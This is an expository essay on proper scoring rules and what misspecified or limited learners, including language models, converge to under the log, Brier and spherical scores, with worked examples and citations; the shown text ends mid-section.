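# What limited and misspecified learners report under different proper scoring rules

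## Scoring rules and learners that cannot express the truth

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by assigning a number to the reported probabilities and the outcome that occurred. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed such a rule in 1950 because he wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting probabilities. Forecasting tournaments now use proper scoring rules. Good Judgment Open uses Brier's rule, and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). These rules also serve as training objectives in machine learning. A language model, for instance, first learns to predict the next fragment of text by maximising a logarithmic score.

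A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport, but it cannot help a learner that is unable to produce the right answer. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of such a learner. The learner sees a number x and reports the probability of a yes/no event. Half the time the answer is no and x is spread evenly between −3 and 1; the other half, the answer is yes and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. So the event never happens when x is below −1, always happens when x is above 1, and happens half the time in between.

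The learner is a logistic regression, so its reports must follow an S-shaped curve in x, and training can change only the curve's steepness and position. Suppose it is trained with the log score on unlimited data. Its best curve rises from about 0.19 at x = −1 to about 0.81 at x = 1, although the right report is 0.5 throughout this interval. The learner could report 0.5 there by flattening its curve completely, but then it would report 0.5 everywhere, and its average score would fall from −0.424 to −0.693. Reporting the true probabilities would give an average score of −0.347, but no logistic curve can match them because they rise in steps, with a flat section at 0.5.

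A learner that cannot express the truth has to be wrong somewhere, and the scoring rule influences where. Under the Brier score, the best curve is flatter and runs from about 0.24 to 0.76 over the same stretch, even though both rules are proper and the data are identical.

### Three proper rules

Let p be the list of true probabilities of the possible outcomes, q the list that the forecaster reports, and S(q, i) the reward when outcome i occurs. The expected reward is

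$$S(q;p) = \sum_i p_i\, S(q,i).$$

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. Much of the recent literature flips the sign and uses penalties or losses, which is equivalent.

Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and the true chance of rain is 0.7. If it reports a probability q of rain, its average score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming that rain is certain. A rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome rated most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all get the same average score.

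Three strictly proper rules matter most. The log score is the logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is twice that probability minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. The spherical score, which came out of psychology in the 1960s, divides the same probability by the length of the reported list, meaning the square root of its summed squares. For a yes/no event the Brier score has a simpler equivalent, minus the squared error. A forecast of 0.7 for rain earns the following:

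| Rule | Reward if outcome i occurs | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $\log q_i$ | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| Brier, yes/no form | minus the squared error | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Brier, general form | $2q_i - \sum_j q_j^2$ | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Spherical | $q_i / \sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}$ | 0.919 | 0.394 |

The two Brier rows are equivalent, since doubling the yes/no score and adding 1 gives the general one. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the forecaster's incentives. Other changes to the reward can change them. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football prediction tournament that uses a proper rule but awards a single prize, so the reward is not proportional to the score. A player who is trailing near the end does better to report 100% for one result than to report honest probabilities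 of 55%, 45% and 0.

### The cost of a wrong report

The regret of a report is the expected score that it gives up:

$$d(p,q) = S(p;p) - S(q;p).$$

If the true chance of rain is 0.5, reporting 0.5 gives an expected Brier score of −0.25 in the yes/no form, and reporting 0.7 gives −0.29. The difference, 0.04, is the regret. A scoring rule is strictly proper when regret is zero at the truth and positive for every other report.

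Regret also has a picture, which makes it easier to see what a choice of rule involves. Write G(p) = S(p; p) for the best expected score available when the truth is p. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight-line function of p, because it just weights fixed payments by the true probabilities. G is the upper edge of all those lines, and the upper edge of a family of lines is convex: it bends upward like a bowl. The line belonging to report q touches the bowl at q and lies below it elsewhere, so it is the tangent there. Regret is the gap, measured at p, between the bowl and the tangent drawn at q:

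$$d(p,q) = G(p) - G(q) - \langle G'(q),\, p-q\rangle.$$

Here G′(q) is the slope of G at q, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the slope by the displacement component by component and adding the results. A gap of this form is a Bregman divergence.

For the yes/no Brier score, G(p) = p² − p. At p = 0.7, G is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4, so the tangent there has the value −0.29 at p = 0.5. G(0.5) is −0.25, and the gap of 0.04 is the regret from reporting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.5. The tangent's values at p = 1 and p = 0 are the scores the 0.7 forecast receives, −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it does not.

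Conversely, every strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule through its tangents, under some technical conditions. This theorem goes back to John McCarthy and Leonard Savage, and Gneiting and Raftery prove it rigorously. There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules, and the curvature of G at each probability determines how heavily the rule weights errors there.

For the log score the regret is

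$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is infinite if the report gives zero probability to something that can happen. For the Brier score in its general form, the regret is the squared distance $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ between the two lists. This treats truth and report symmetrically, which KL divergence does not.

The spherical regret takes a little geometry. Think of p and q as arrows from the origin, with an angle θ between them. The expected spherical score of q works out to the length of p times the cosine of θ, so honesty earns the full length of p and the regret is

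$$\lVert p\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

With a truth of 0.5 and a report of 0.7, the angle is about 22 degrees and the spherical regret is about 0.051. The log regret for the same mistake is about 0.087. The two regrets are on different scales, so comparing their sizes means little. The important difference is how each rule ranks different mistakes. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. The choice among strictly proper rules does not affect which candidate wins in the long run if one of them is the truth, but it can if all of them are wrong.

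### Scoring only what happened

The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. MacKay gives the example of an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana. One player gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the second player has the higher log score, having given that result more probability. But the first player has the higher Brier and spherical scores, having spread the remaining probability more evenly, which MacKay finds rather unfair.

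With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is essentially the only proper rule whose payment depends only on the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. Suppose such a rule pays $s_i(q_i)$ when outcome i occurs. At the best report, shifting a small amount of reported probability from one outcome to another must gain nothing, so $p_i\, s_i'(q_i)$ has to be the same for every outcome. Properness requires this to hold at q = p. Now take three outcomes, keep $p_1$ fixed and move probability from the second to the third. The product for outcome 1 stays the same, so the product for outcome 2 must too, even though $p_2$ has changed. Therefore $s_2'(p_2) = c/p_2$ for some constant c, which makes $s_2$ a logarithm, up to scale and an added constant.

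The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because fixing $p_1$ also fixes $p_2$. Every yes/no rule therefore depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred.

José Bernardo proved the general result in 1979 and thought the property, called locality, was the right one for judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call that debatable. Atmospheric scientists have wanted rules that give credit for near misses, so that a forecast of 19 degrees beats one of 5 when the temperature is 20. None of the three rules does this, so the objection is a reason to look beyond all three, not to prefer Brier or spherical. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, loosen the locality requirement by letting the score for a continuous quantity depend on the slope and higher derivatives of the reported density at the observed value. They find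 a large family of further proper rules.

### Three reasons why a report misses the truth

A learner under a proper rule can still be wrong because it lacks information, because its model class (the set of reports it can produce) leaves out the truth, or because its training is unfinished. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) distinguish nearly the same causes in *DEUP*. By their definition, which is the relevant one here, a learner is misspecified if the best possible predictor, given its inputs, lies outside its model class. Logistic regression in the staircase example is misspecified in this sense.

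Missing information is a different problem. Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.9 on half of all overcast mornings and 0.1 on the other half, and that only a barometer can distinguish them. Under every strictly proper rule, a forecaster without a barometer should report 0.5 every time. Its expected yes/no Brier score is −0.25, compared with −0.09 for a forecaster with a barometer. The difference of 0.16 is the average squared distance of 0.9 and 0.1 from 0.5.

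Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, apply this reasoning to language models. A user who asks "Who won the race?" has a particular race in mind that the prompt does not specify. The paper measures this vagueness by the expected improvement in the best achievable score once the user's intent is clear. The estimate of this quantity was higher for a deliberately damaged question than for an intact one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the estimates of the model's own error and of the remaining randomness, the figure was between 52% and 58%. On a set of naturally ambiguous questions, the vagueness estimate did less well, at 60 to 67%.

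The three shortfalls add up exactly. Let $p_z$ be the truth given all the relevant information, p the truth given only what the learner sees, q* the best report in the learner's class, and q̂ the report it actually makes. Averaged over situations, the total loss relative to full information is

$$\underbrace{G(p_z)-G(p)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{G(p)-S(q^*;p)}_{\text{restricted class}} + \underbrace{S(q^*;p)-S(\hat q;p)}_{\text{unfinished training}}.$$

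No term is negative. In the staircase example, the middle term is about 0.08 under the log score. More data of the same kind, with enough computation to use them, can shrink the training term towards zero as the learner approaches its best approximation, but this does not change the other two terms. More mornings without a barometer still support a report of 0.5. *Operator Learning* (2025) states that the error due to a restricted class does not vanish even as the sample grows without limit. A richer class would reduce that error, but, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes, the best member of a larger class is harder to find with limited data.

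In a real system it can be hard to tell a restricted class from unfinished training. A language model's final layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into probabilities for a vocabulary that is often many times larger, so the model cannot express some combinations of next-word distributions. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that this limit is less severe than it looks, because even two internal numbers are enough to give the most likely word its correct probability. They then trained a model on a toy language in which every sentence repeats one symbol. The model could in principle express this language perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols it failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried, because the narrow final layer also compresses the training signal as it passes back through the network.

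Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, looked for the same gap in models trained on ordinary text. A model that could express any distribution would get its highest log score on the training data by matching the frequencies with which each word follows each context. Izzo compared these frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The match was almost perfect on a fifth of the sampled contexts, but a long tail of contexts showed large differences. The narrow final layer did not seem to be the cause, because an otherwise unconstrained approximation with an equally narrow layer fitted the frequencies of some 84,000 contexts far better than any of the trained models. Fitting those contexts is much easier than fitting the whole corpus, however, so the test does not rule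 out the layer entirely. In the larger models that Izzo could compare across repeated training runs, the runs differed less from one another, on average, than from the frequencies, which suggests that some of the error is systematic.

Lahlou and colleagues offer a reason why such an error might not fit neatly under either label. A limited computing budget and the tendencies of the training algorithm keep a learner from reaching some of the parameter settings its architecture allows. It can therefore behave as if it were misspecified even when one of those settings would give the right answer.

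## What a limited learner converges to, and when the rule makes no difference

Take an event that happens 15% of the time and a learner that can report only 0.01 or 0.35. Both reports are wrong, and which of them is the smaller mistake depends on the rule:

| Rule | Regret of reporting 0.01 | Regret of reporting 0.35 | Observed frequency above which 0.35 scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.277 | 0.101 | 10.6% |
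| Brier, yes/no form | 0.020 | 0.040 | 18% |
| Spherical | 0.012 | 0.044 | 20.5% |

The learner doesn't know that the true probability is 15%, so it can't compute these regrets, but it can compute the average score each report would have received on past observations. If the event happened in a fraction f of them, that average is f times the report's score for a yes plus (1 − f) times its score for a no, which is the expected score with f in place of the true probability. As observations accumulate, f approaches 0.15, so a learner trained with the log score ends up reporting 0.35, and one trained with the Brier or spherical score ends up reporting 0.01.

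The same argument works for any model class. Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the report that a learner with parameters θ makes in situation x, and let $y_t$ be the outcome of observation t. Then, as n grows,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n S(q_\theta(x_t),y_t)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(q_\theta(x);p(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[G(p(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d(p(x),q_\theta(x))\big].$$

The arrow follows from the law of large numbers, and the equality follows from the definition of regret, averaged over situations. The term with G does not depend on θ, so the θ with the highest expected score has the lowest average regret. The learner approaches this member of the class.

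Maximising the average log score is maximum likelihood estimation, and the result for this case is old. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive it in the steps above, with KL divergence as the regret, and cite White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) for the rigorous conditions. White credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber, who worked independently in the 1960s, with first asking what the estimate converges to when the model is wrong.

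White also found that the standard significance tests become invalid. Suppose a statistician fits an exponential distribution to waiting times that are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes. The fitted distribution converges to the exponential with the right mean, 10 minutes. But the usual formula for the sampling error is based on a standard deviation equal to the mean, as in an exponential. The true standard deviation is only 5.8 minutes, so the formula overstates the error by a factor of 1.7. The Stanford notes give the correction, which uses the spread of the actual data.

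### Conditions, and how they fail

The law of large numbers applies to each θ separately, which doesn't guarantee that the θ with the best average score on past cases will do well on new ones. If a learner can memorise any table of cases and no case ever recurs, then at every sample size some table fits the past perfectly but is useless for the next case. To rule this out, the largest gap between average and expected score across the class has to shrink to zero as the sample grows.

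*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives sufficient conditions for convergence with yes/no events and any strictly proper rule. The conditions are that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the reports vary smoothly with the parameters, the process that produces the data does not drift, observations far apart in time are nearly independent, and the inputs and scores do not take extreme values too often. The last condition is largely unnecessary for the Brier and spherical scores because they are bounded.

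Even then, the learner may not settle on one report. For example, suppose a learner can report only 0.3 or 0.7 as the probability that a fair coin lands heads. Both reports have the same expected score under all three rules, and the learner prefers 0.7 whenever it has seen more heads than tails. In fair coin tossing, the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals, so the learner keeps switching reports however much data it has. This does little harm as measured by the scoring rule, since both reports have the same regret, but it matters to anyone who acts on the report.

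The log score can be infinitely bad. If the learner in the opening example could report 0 instead of 0.01, that report would have a perfect average log score until the event first happened, and an average of minus infinity from then on. If every member of the class gives zero probability to something that can happen, they all have infinite regret and there is no best approximation to converge to. Under the Brier score, a report of 0 has a regret of only 0.0225 in this example, and the learner would converge to it.

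The theorem also concerns the best-scoring member of the class, which training may not find. For a logistic regression, the log score has a single peak, but the Brier score can have several, with nearly flat regions between them. Training adjusts the curve in proportion to how fast the score changes as the curve moves. If the event happens, this rate under the log score is 0.5 for a report of 0.5 and almost 1 for a report of 0.001. Under the yes/no Brier score, it falls from 0.25 to 0.002. A learner that starts out confidently wrong can therefore stay that way for a long time under the Brier score, and its final report then depends on where it started as well as on which approximation is best.

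Under every rule, the limit of a misspecified learner also changes with the mix of situations, even if the truth in each one stays the same, because the average regret weights each situation by how common it is. In the staircase example of the previous section, the best logistic curve would be flat at 0.5 if every x fell between −1 and 1. In *Models as Approximations*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) define the quantity a regression estimates as well specified if it does not depend on how common the different inputs are. A misspecified learner that is the best approximation in one population may not be the best in another.

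If the learner's model class contains the true distribution, the choice among strictly proper rules affects only how quickly the learner converges to it, and the log score is the efficient choice. Otherwise, different rules usually lead to different limits, except in some symmetric cases. Elliott and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, with the slope as its only free parameter, to a million simulated observations whose true probabilities followed a more complicated curve. The fitted slope was 0.60 under the log score, 0.51 under the Brier score and 0.45 under the spherical score. At the top of the range, where the event was practically certain, these slopes imply reports of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.86.

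Training with the log score does not always produce bolder forecasts. In another of their simulations, the log score gave the flattest curve, with a slope of 0.43 against 0.57 and 0.65 for the other two scores. At the top of the range, the true chance of a "no" was about 4%. The log-trained curve put it at 1.3%, the Brier-trained curve at 0.3% and the spherical-trained curve at 0.15%. In both simulations, the log-trained curve was closest to the truth at the end of the range where one outcome was nearly certain.

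### Situations that look the same

Not having some information, as when the forecaster has no barometer, never makes the learner's report depend on the rule. If two equally common situations with true probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 look identical to the learner, every strictly proper rule leads it to report 0.3.

The proof takes one line. Let the indistinguishable situations z have frequencies $\pi_z$ and truths $p_z$, and let $\bar p=\sum_z\pi_z p_z$ be their average. For any single report q,

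$$\sum_z \pi_z\,S(q;p_z)=\sum_z\pi_z\sum_i p_{z,i}\,S(q,i)=\sum_i \bar p_i\,S(q,i)=S(q;\bar p).$$

For a fixed report, the expected score is linear in the true probabilities, so its average over situations equals the expected score in a single situation whose true probabilities are the average, $\bar p$. Because the rule is strictly proper, $\bar p$ is the unique best report.

In *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005) prove the same fact in terms of divergences and show that reporting q instead of $\bar p$ raises the average regret by exactly $d(\bar p,q)$. With truths of 0.1 and 0.5, a report of 0.3 has an average Brier regret of 0.04, and a report of 0.4 has 0.05. The difference of 0.01 is the squared distance between the two reports. They call the result surprising because a Bregman divergence need not be a convex function of the report, and without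 convexity one might expect several competing optima. They also state the converse, that among smooth measures of error, only Bregman divergences have the average as the best single report in every case.

So the rules lead to different reports only if something prevents the learner from reporting the average. The 15% event at the start of this section might have a 5% chance on some days and a 25% chance on others. If the learner cannot tell those days apart, the probability it has to match is still 0.15, and it still reports 0.35 or 0.01, depending on the rule, because its class does not contain 0.15.

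*The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that if one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, and both report the right probabilities given what they know, the better-informed forecaster scores at least as well on average under every proper rule. Under a strictly proper rule, the two tie only if the extra information never changes the forecast. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) adds that under these conditions every suitable rule ranks the two forecasters in the same order. Both results require one forecaster's information to include the other's, and this condition fails when a learner can choose what to ignore.

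### Choosing what to merge

Suppose a harbour office studies the weather each morning and then hoists one of two flags. Skippers see only the flag. Three kinds of morning are equally common, with storm probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.45, so two kinds must share a flag.

Once the office has decided which kinds share a flag, the previous argument fixes the flag's meaning under every rule: it is the average of the storm probabilities it covers. What remains open is the grouping. Merging situations costs the difference between what the office could have scored with separate reports and what it scores with a shared one,

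$$\sum_z \pi_z\,G(p_z)-\sum_m \pi_m\,G(\bar p_m),$$

where m runs over the flags, $\pi_m$ is how often each one flies and $\bar p_m$ is what it means. The costs, averaged over all mornings, are:

| Mornings that share a flag | What the flags mean | Log | Brier, yes/no form | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.45 | 0.01 and 0.325 | **0.0242** | 0.0104 | 0.0123 |
| 0.01 and 0.20 | 0.105 and 0.45 | 0.0385 | **0.0060** | **0.0041** |
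| 0.01 and 0.45 | 0.20 and 0.23 | 0.1115 | 0.0323 | 0.0312 |

An office that maximises the log score keeps the safe mornings separate and tells skippers either 1% or 32.5%. With the Brier or spherical score, it keeps the dangerous mornings separate and tells skippers either 10.5% or 45%.

The curvature of G explains the difference. The two lower probabilities are 0.19 apart and the two upper ones 0.25. The Brier score's G is equally curved everywhere, so only these distances matter, and merging the upper pair adds (0.25/0.19)² = 1.73 times as much expected loss as merging the lower pair. The log score's G is about 2.3 times as sharply curved at 0.105 as at 0.325, so merging the lower pair adds more loss despite the smaller distance. Two thirds of that added loss comes from the safest mornings, when skippers hear 10.5% and the true probability is 1%. The spherical score's G is flatter near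 0.105 than near 0.325, so it favors merging the lower pair more strongly than the Brier score does.

If the outer probabilities stay at 0.01 and 0.45 and the middle one varies, the best grouping switches from the lower pair to the upper pair when the middle probability passes about 0.17 under the log score, 0.23 under Brier and 0.26 under spherical. All three rules give the same grouping below about 0.17 and above about 0.26. The choice of rule matters only between those values, where the two groupings score fairly close to each other.

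The two groupings also show why Patton's condition is needed. They can be seen as two forecasters, one who can recognise only safe mornings and one who can recognise only dangerous mornings. Both report exactly the right probabilities given what they can see, but neither knows everything the other knows, and the log score ranks them in the opposite order from the other two rules.

Banerjee and colleagues treat this kind of problem as clustering, which means sorting items into a fixed number of groups, each with one representative. They show that the total spread of the items, measured by any Bregman divergence, equals the spread between the groups plus the spread within them. The spread within groups is the average score lost by merging situations. If the items are probability distributions and the divergence is KL, the total spread is the mutual information between situation and outcome,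 which is how much knowing the situation reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. An office that maximises the log score therefore picks the grouping that preserves the most mutual information, while one that maximises the Brier score preserves the most variance. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) shows similarly that when forecasts over time are judged by the log score, a new variable helps only as far as it increases the mutual information with the future.

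The same choice arises at every question in a decision tree, a model that sorts cases into groups by a series of questions and gives one report per group. The two usual criteria for picking a question, entropy and the Gini index, correspond to the log and Brier scores.

The standard procedure for seeking the best grouping alternates between two steps. It assigns each situation to the message whose report has the least regret there, then resets each message's report to the average of the situations assigned to it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the total regret never rises and that the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, though the resulting grouping may be only locally best.

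This happens in the harbour example. Suppose the office trains with the log score and starts with the 0.01 and 0.20 mornings sharing a flag. On a 0.20 morning, the shared report of 0.105 has a regret of 0.039, while the other flag's report of 0.45 has a regret of 0.138. The morning therefore keeps its flag, and the office never discovers that the other grouping would reduce overall regret by about a third once the reports had adjusted. The first two groupings in the table are both stable in this way under all three rules, so an office that uses this procedure can end up with either, depending on where it starts and whatever rule it trains on.

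### Reporting a belief and forming one

In the cases so far, the scoring rule has affected what the learner comes to believe. A tournament forecaster usually has beliefs already, and the rule is used only to score the report. The forecaster's best report is then the same under any strictly proper rule: what they actually believe.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a forecaster who can put effort into refining a belief before reporting it. All proper rules reward honest reporting of the resulting belief, but they differ in which investigations they reward most. Suppose a forecaster could find out whether a 5% risk is really 1% or 9%, or whether a 50% chance is really 46% or 54%. The two discoveries are worth the same under the Brier score, but the discovery about the 5% risk is worth six times as much under the log score. A forecaster with limited time would therefore learn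 different things under the two rules, while reporting honestly under both.

A Bayesian learner forms its beliefs in a step entirely separate from reporting them. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis in its class, and after each observation it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to what happened. In the earlier example, the event has a true probability of 0.15. If the two hypotheses are 0.01 and 0.35, equally likely at first, each occurrence of the event multiplies the odds in favour of 0.35 by 35, and each non-occurrence multiplies them by 0.66. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.18 per observation, which is the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the true distribution. After a thousand observations, the learner is almost certain of 0.35.

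Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the beliefs of a misspecified Bayesian learner become confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may have more than one member. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the analysis to very large classes of hypotheses and show that belief concentrates near those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If several tie, belief need not settle on one. For example, consider a fair coin and a learner that initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.7. The log odds in favor of 0.7 are 0.85 times the lead of heads over tails. After 10,000 tosses, one side typically leads by around 100, so the learner is usually almost certain of one hypothesis,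 but it never stops switching between them.

Scoring the Bayesian by the Brier score changes none of this. Once it believes 0.35, it reports 0.35 because it expects that report to score highest, but its actual average is −0.1675. A learner trained directly on the Brier score settles on 0.01 and averages −0.1471. Before seeing any data, the Bayesian would have reported the average of its two hypotheses, 0.18, and averaged −0.1284. The evidence made its forecasts worse by both the Brier score and the log score, with log regret rising from 0.003 to 0.101. Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, so it does not allow for a blend of two false ones that might predict better than either.

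Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, change the way the beliefs form. They build on a framework by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker in which belief in a hypothesis grows with its total score on the data:

$$\text{posterior}(\theta)\;\propto\;\text{prior}(\theta)\,\exp\Big(w\sum_{t}S(q_\theta,y_t)\Big).$$

With the log score and a weight w of 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, because the exponential of the summed logarithms is the product of the probabilities. With another proper rule, belief concentrates on the hypothesis that scores best under that rule. Under the yes/no Brier score, an occurrence of the event in the example multiplies the odds in favour of 0.35 by 1.75 instead of 35, and a non-occurrence multiplies them by 0.88. The logarithm of the odds now falls by an average of 0.02 per observation instead of rising, and the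 learner comes to believe 0.01.

Jewson and colleagues interpret the posterior as the probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth, by whichever divergence the user has chosen, because it cannot be the probability that a hypothesis is true if all of them are false. They require the prior to be a belief about the same thing. They treat the choice of divergence, like the choice of prior, as a subjective judgement that is part of the analysis. If the model happens to be right, Bayes' rule uses the data most efficiently, and their alternatives leave more uncertainty after the same number of observations.

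The choice of the weight w is less well justified. Doubling a proper rule does not change what this learner converges to, but it doubles the rate at which the learner becomes certain. Jewson and colleagues set w to 1 and argue that the standard form of each divergence leaves nothing arbitrary, but the standard form is itself a convention. For example, the yes/no and general forms of the Brier score are equivalent rules that differ by a factor of two. A user who needs to know how confident to be, as well as which hypothesis is favored, has to justify the scale separately.

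### Why no proper rule gives the reversed KL divergence

Swapping truth and report in the KL divergence gives a different measure of error, $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$. It is finite when the report gives zero probability to a possible outcome, but infinite when the report gives any positive probability to an impossible one. No proper scoring rule makes a learner minimise this measure, though minimising it may well be desirable.

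The obstacle is the linearity that made pooling work. In a comparison of two reports' regrets, the G terms cancel:

$$d(p,q_1)-d(p,q_2)=S(q_2;p)-S(q_1;p).$$

Expected scores are straight-line functions of p, so this difference must be one too, a property that Parry and colleagues list among those that characterise the divergences of proper rules. For the reversed KL divergence and a yes/no event, the difference is instead a constant plus

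$$(q_2-q_1)\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is curved. Compare the reports 0.5 and 0.2. When the truth is 0.1, the reversed divergence of 0.5 exceeds that of 0.2 by 0.466. When the truth is 0.5, the difference is −0.193. On a straight line the value at 0.3 would be halfway between, at 0.137, but it is 0.061. For ordinary KL divergence the three differences are 0.331, 0.054 and −0.223, and the middle one is exactly halfway.

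The same conclusion holds when a learner pools situations it can't tell apart. If situations with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 look identical, the single report that minimizes the average reversed divergence is 0.25, but every strictly proper rule leads to 0.3.

A learner sees outcomes but never the true probabilities, so in training it can replace the expected score with the average score on its data. This works only if the part of the divergence that varies with the report depends on the true distribution solely through such an expectation. Buja and colleagues show that divergences meeting this requirement come from proper scoring rules. Other divergences, such as Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two distributions, require an estimate of the true distribution first. Jewson and colleagues construct a belief update for Hellinger distance using a density estimated from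 the data, but the learner can then reach different conclusions depending on whether the same data arrive all at once or in two batches.

The difficulty disappears when the target is a known formula instead of a stream of outcomes. When statisticians approximate a complicated but computable distribution with a simpler one, they often minimise the reversed KL divergence, and the resulting approximation tends to fit only one peak of a two-peaked target.

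## When each rule spreads probability and when it concentrates it

The log score is said to make a learner put some probability wherever the true distribution does, even if it must also put some where the true distribution has none. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this happens because the log score infinitely penalizes a model for ruling out a text in the training data but does not directly penalize it for giving probability to texts that never occur. On this argument, a model that varies smoothly also gives probability to texts that lie between the ones it has to cover.

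The usual illustration fits a bell curve to data it is too simple to match. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single round bell curve to data from a mixture of several. Minimising KL divergence, as training on the log score does, gave a curve that covered all the data along with a lot of empty space, while minimising maximum mean discrepancy or Jensen–Shannon divergence gave one that fitted a single cluster and missed the rest. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) draws the same contrast between KL divergence and its reversed form, and mentions Ian Goodfellow's suggestion that the spread-out fit may explain why image generators trained with KL divergence produce poor images.

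The Brier and spherical scores have bounded penalties, so a learner scored by either one can concentrate, meaning that it fits part of the truth closely and gives the rest little or no probability. Whether it does so depends on what else it can report. Neither the reversed KL divergence nor the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the regret of a proper scoring rule, so their behaviour doesn't show how these two scores behave.

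### Two pumps and a coin

Suppose two pumps in a cellar run off the same power supply. On half of all stormy nights the power fails and both pumps stop, and on the other half both keep running. The true probabilities of zero, one and two stopped pumps are (1/2, 0, 1/2). A forecaster treats the pumps as two independent tosses of the same coin, which stops each pump with probability t. Its reports must have the form

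$$\big((1-t)^2,\; 2t(1-t),\; t^2\big).$$

Write s = t(1 − t), which lies between 0 and 1/4. The expected log score is ½ log(1 − t)² + ½ log t² = log s, so the best s is the largest, 1/4, and the coin is fair. The Brier regret works out to 0.5 − 2s + 6s², which is lowest at s = 1/6, with t at about 0.21 or 0.79. The square of the expected spherical score is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{(1-2s)^2}{1-4s+6s^2}=\frac14\left(1-\frac{2s^2}{1-4s+6s^2}\right),$$

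which is highest at s = 0, where the coin always lands the same way.

| Rule | Best report for 0, 1 and 2 stopped pumps | How often a bet on the likeliest outcome wins | Reported cost of insuring 100 against both stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | never | 25 |
| Brier | 0.62, 0.33, 0.04, or its mirror image | half the time | 4, or 62 |
| Spherical | 1, 0, 0, or its mirror image | half the time | 0, or 100 |

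The log-trained report gives the highest probability to a single stopped pump, which never occurs, so someone who bets on the report's most likely outcome always loses. The same strategy wins half the time with either of the other reports, and no bet does better.

The order is reversed for an insurer. The true cost of the cover is 50 a night. An insurer that sets its price from the log-trained report loses 25 on an average stormy night, while one that uses the first Brier report loses about 46, and one that uses the first spherical report loses about 50. If the insurer uses the mirror image of either report, the customer overpays instead. Whether a learner gives the first report or its mirror image depends on which kind of night has been more common in its data.

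The log-trained report also gives the correct probability of stopping for each pump considered separately, which is 50%. A repair firm paid per pump could use it to budget. The Brier-trained report gives 21% or 79%, and the spherical-trained report gives 0% or 100%.

In this example, the log score spreads the probability most, the Brier score less, and the spherical score least, as is commonly claimed.

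### One bell curve for two peaks

Now suppose the true distribution is an equal mixture of two bell curves (normal distributions) with standard deviation 1, centred at −a and a. The learner can report only a single bell curve, with centre m and standard deviation σ. The scoring formulas are the same, except that densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

For the log score, the best bell has the same mean and variance as the truth. Its expected score is, up to a constant,

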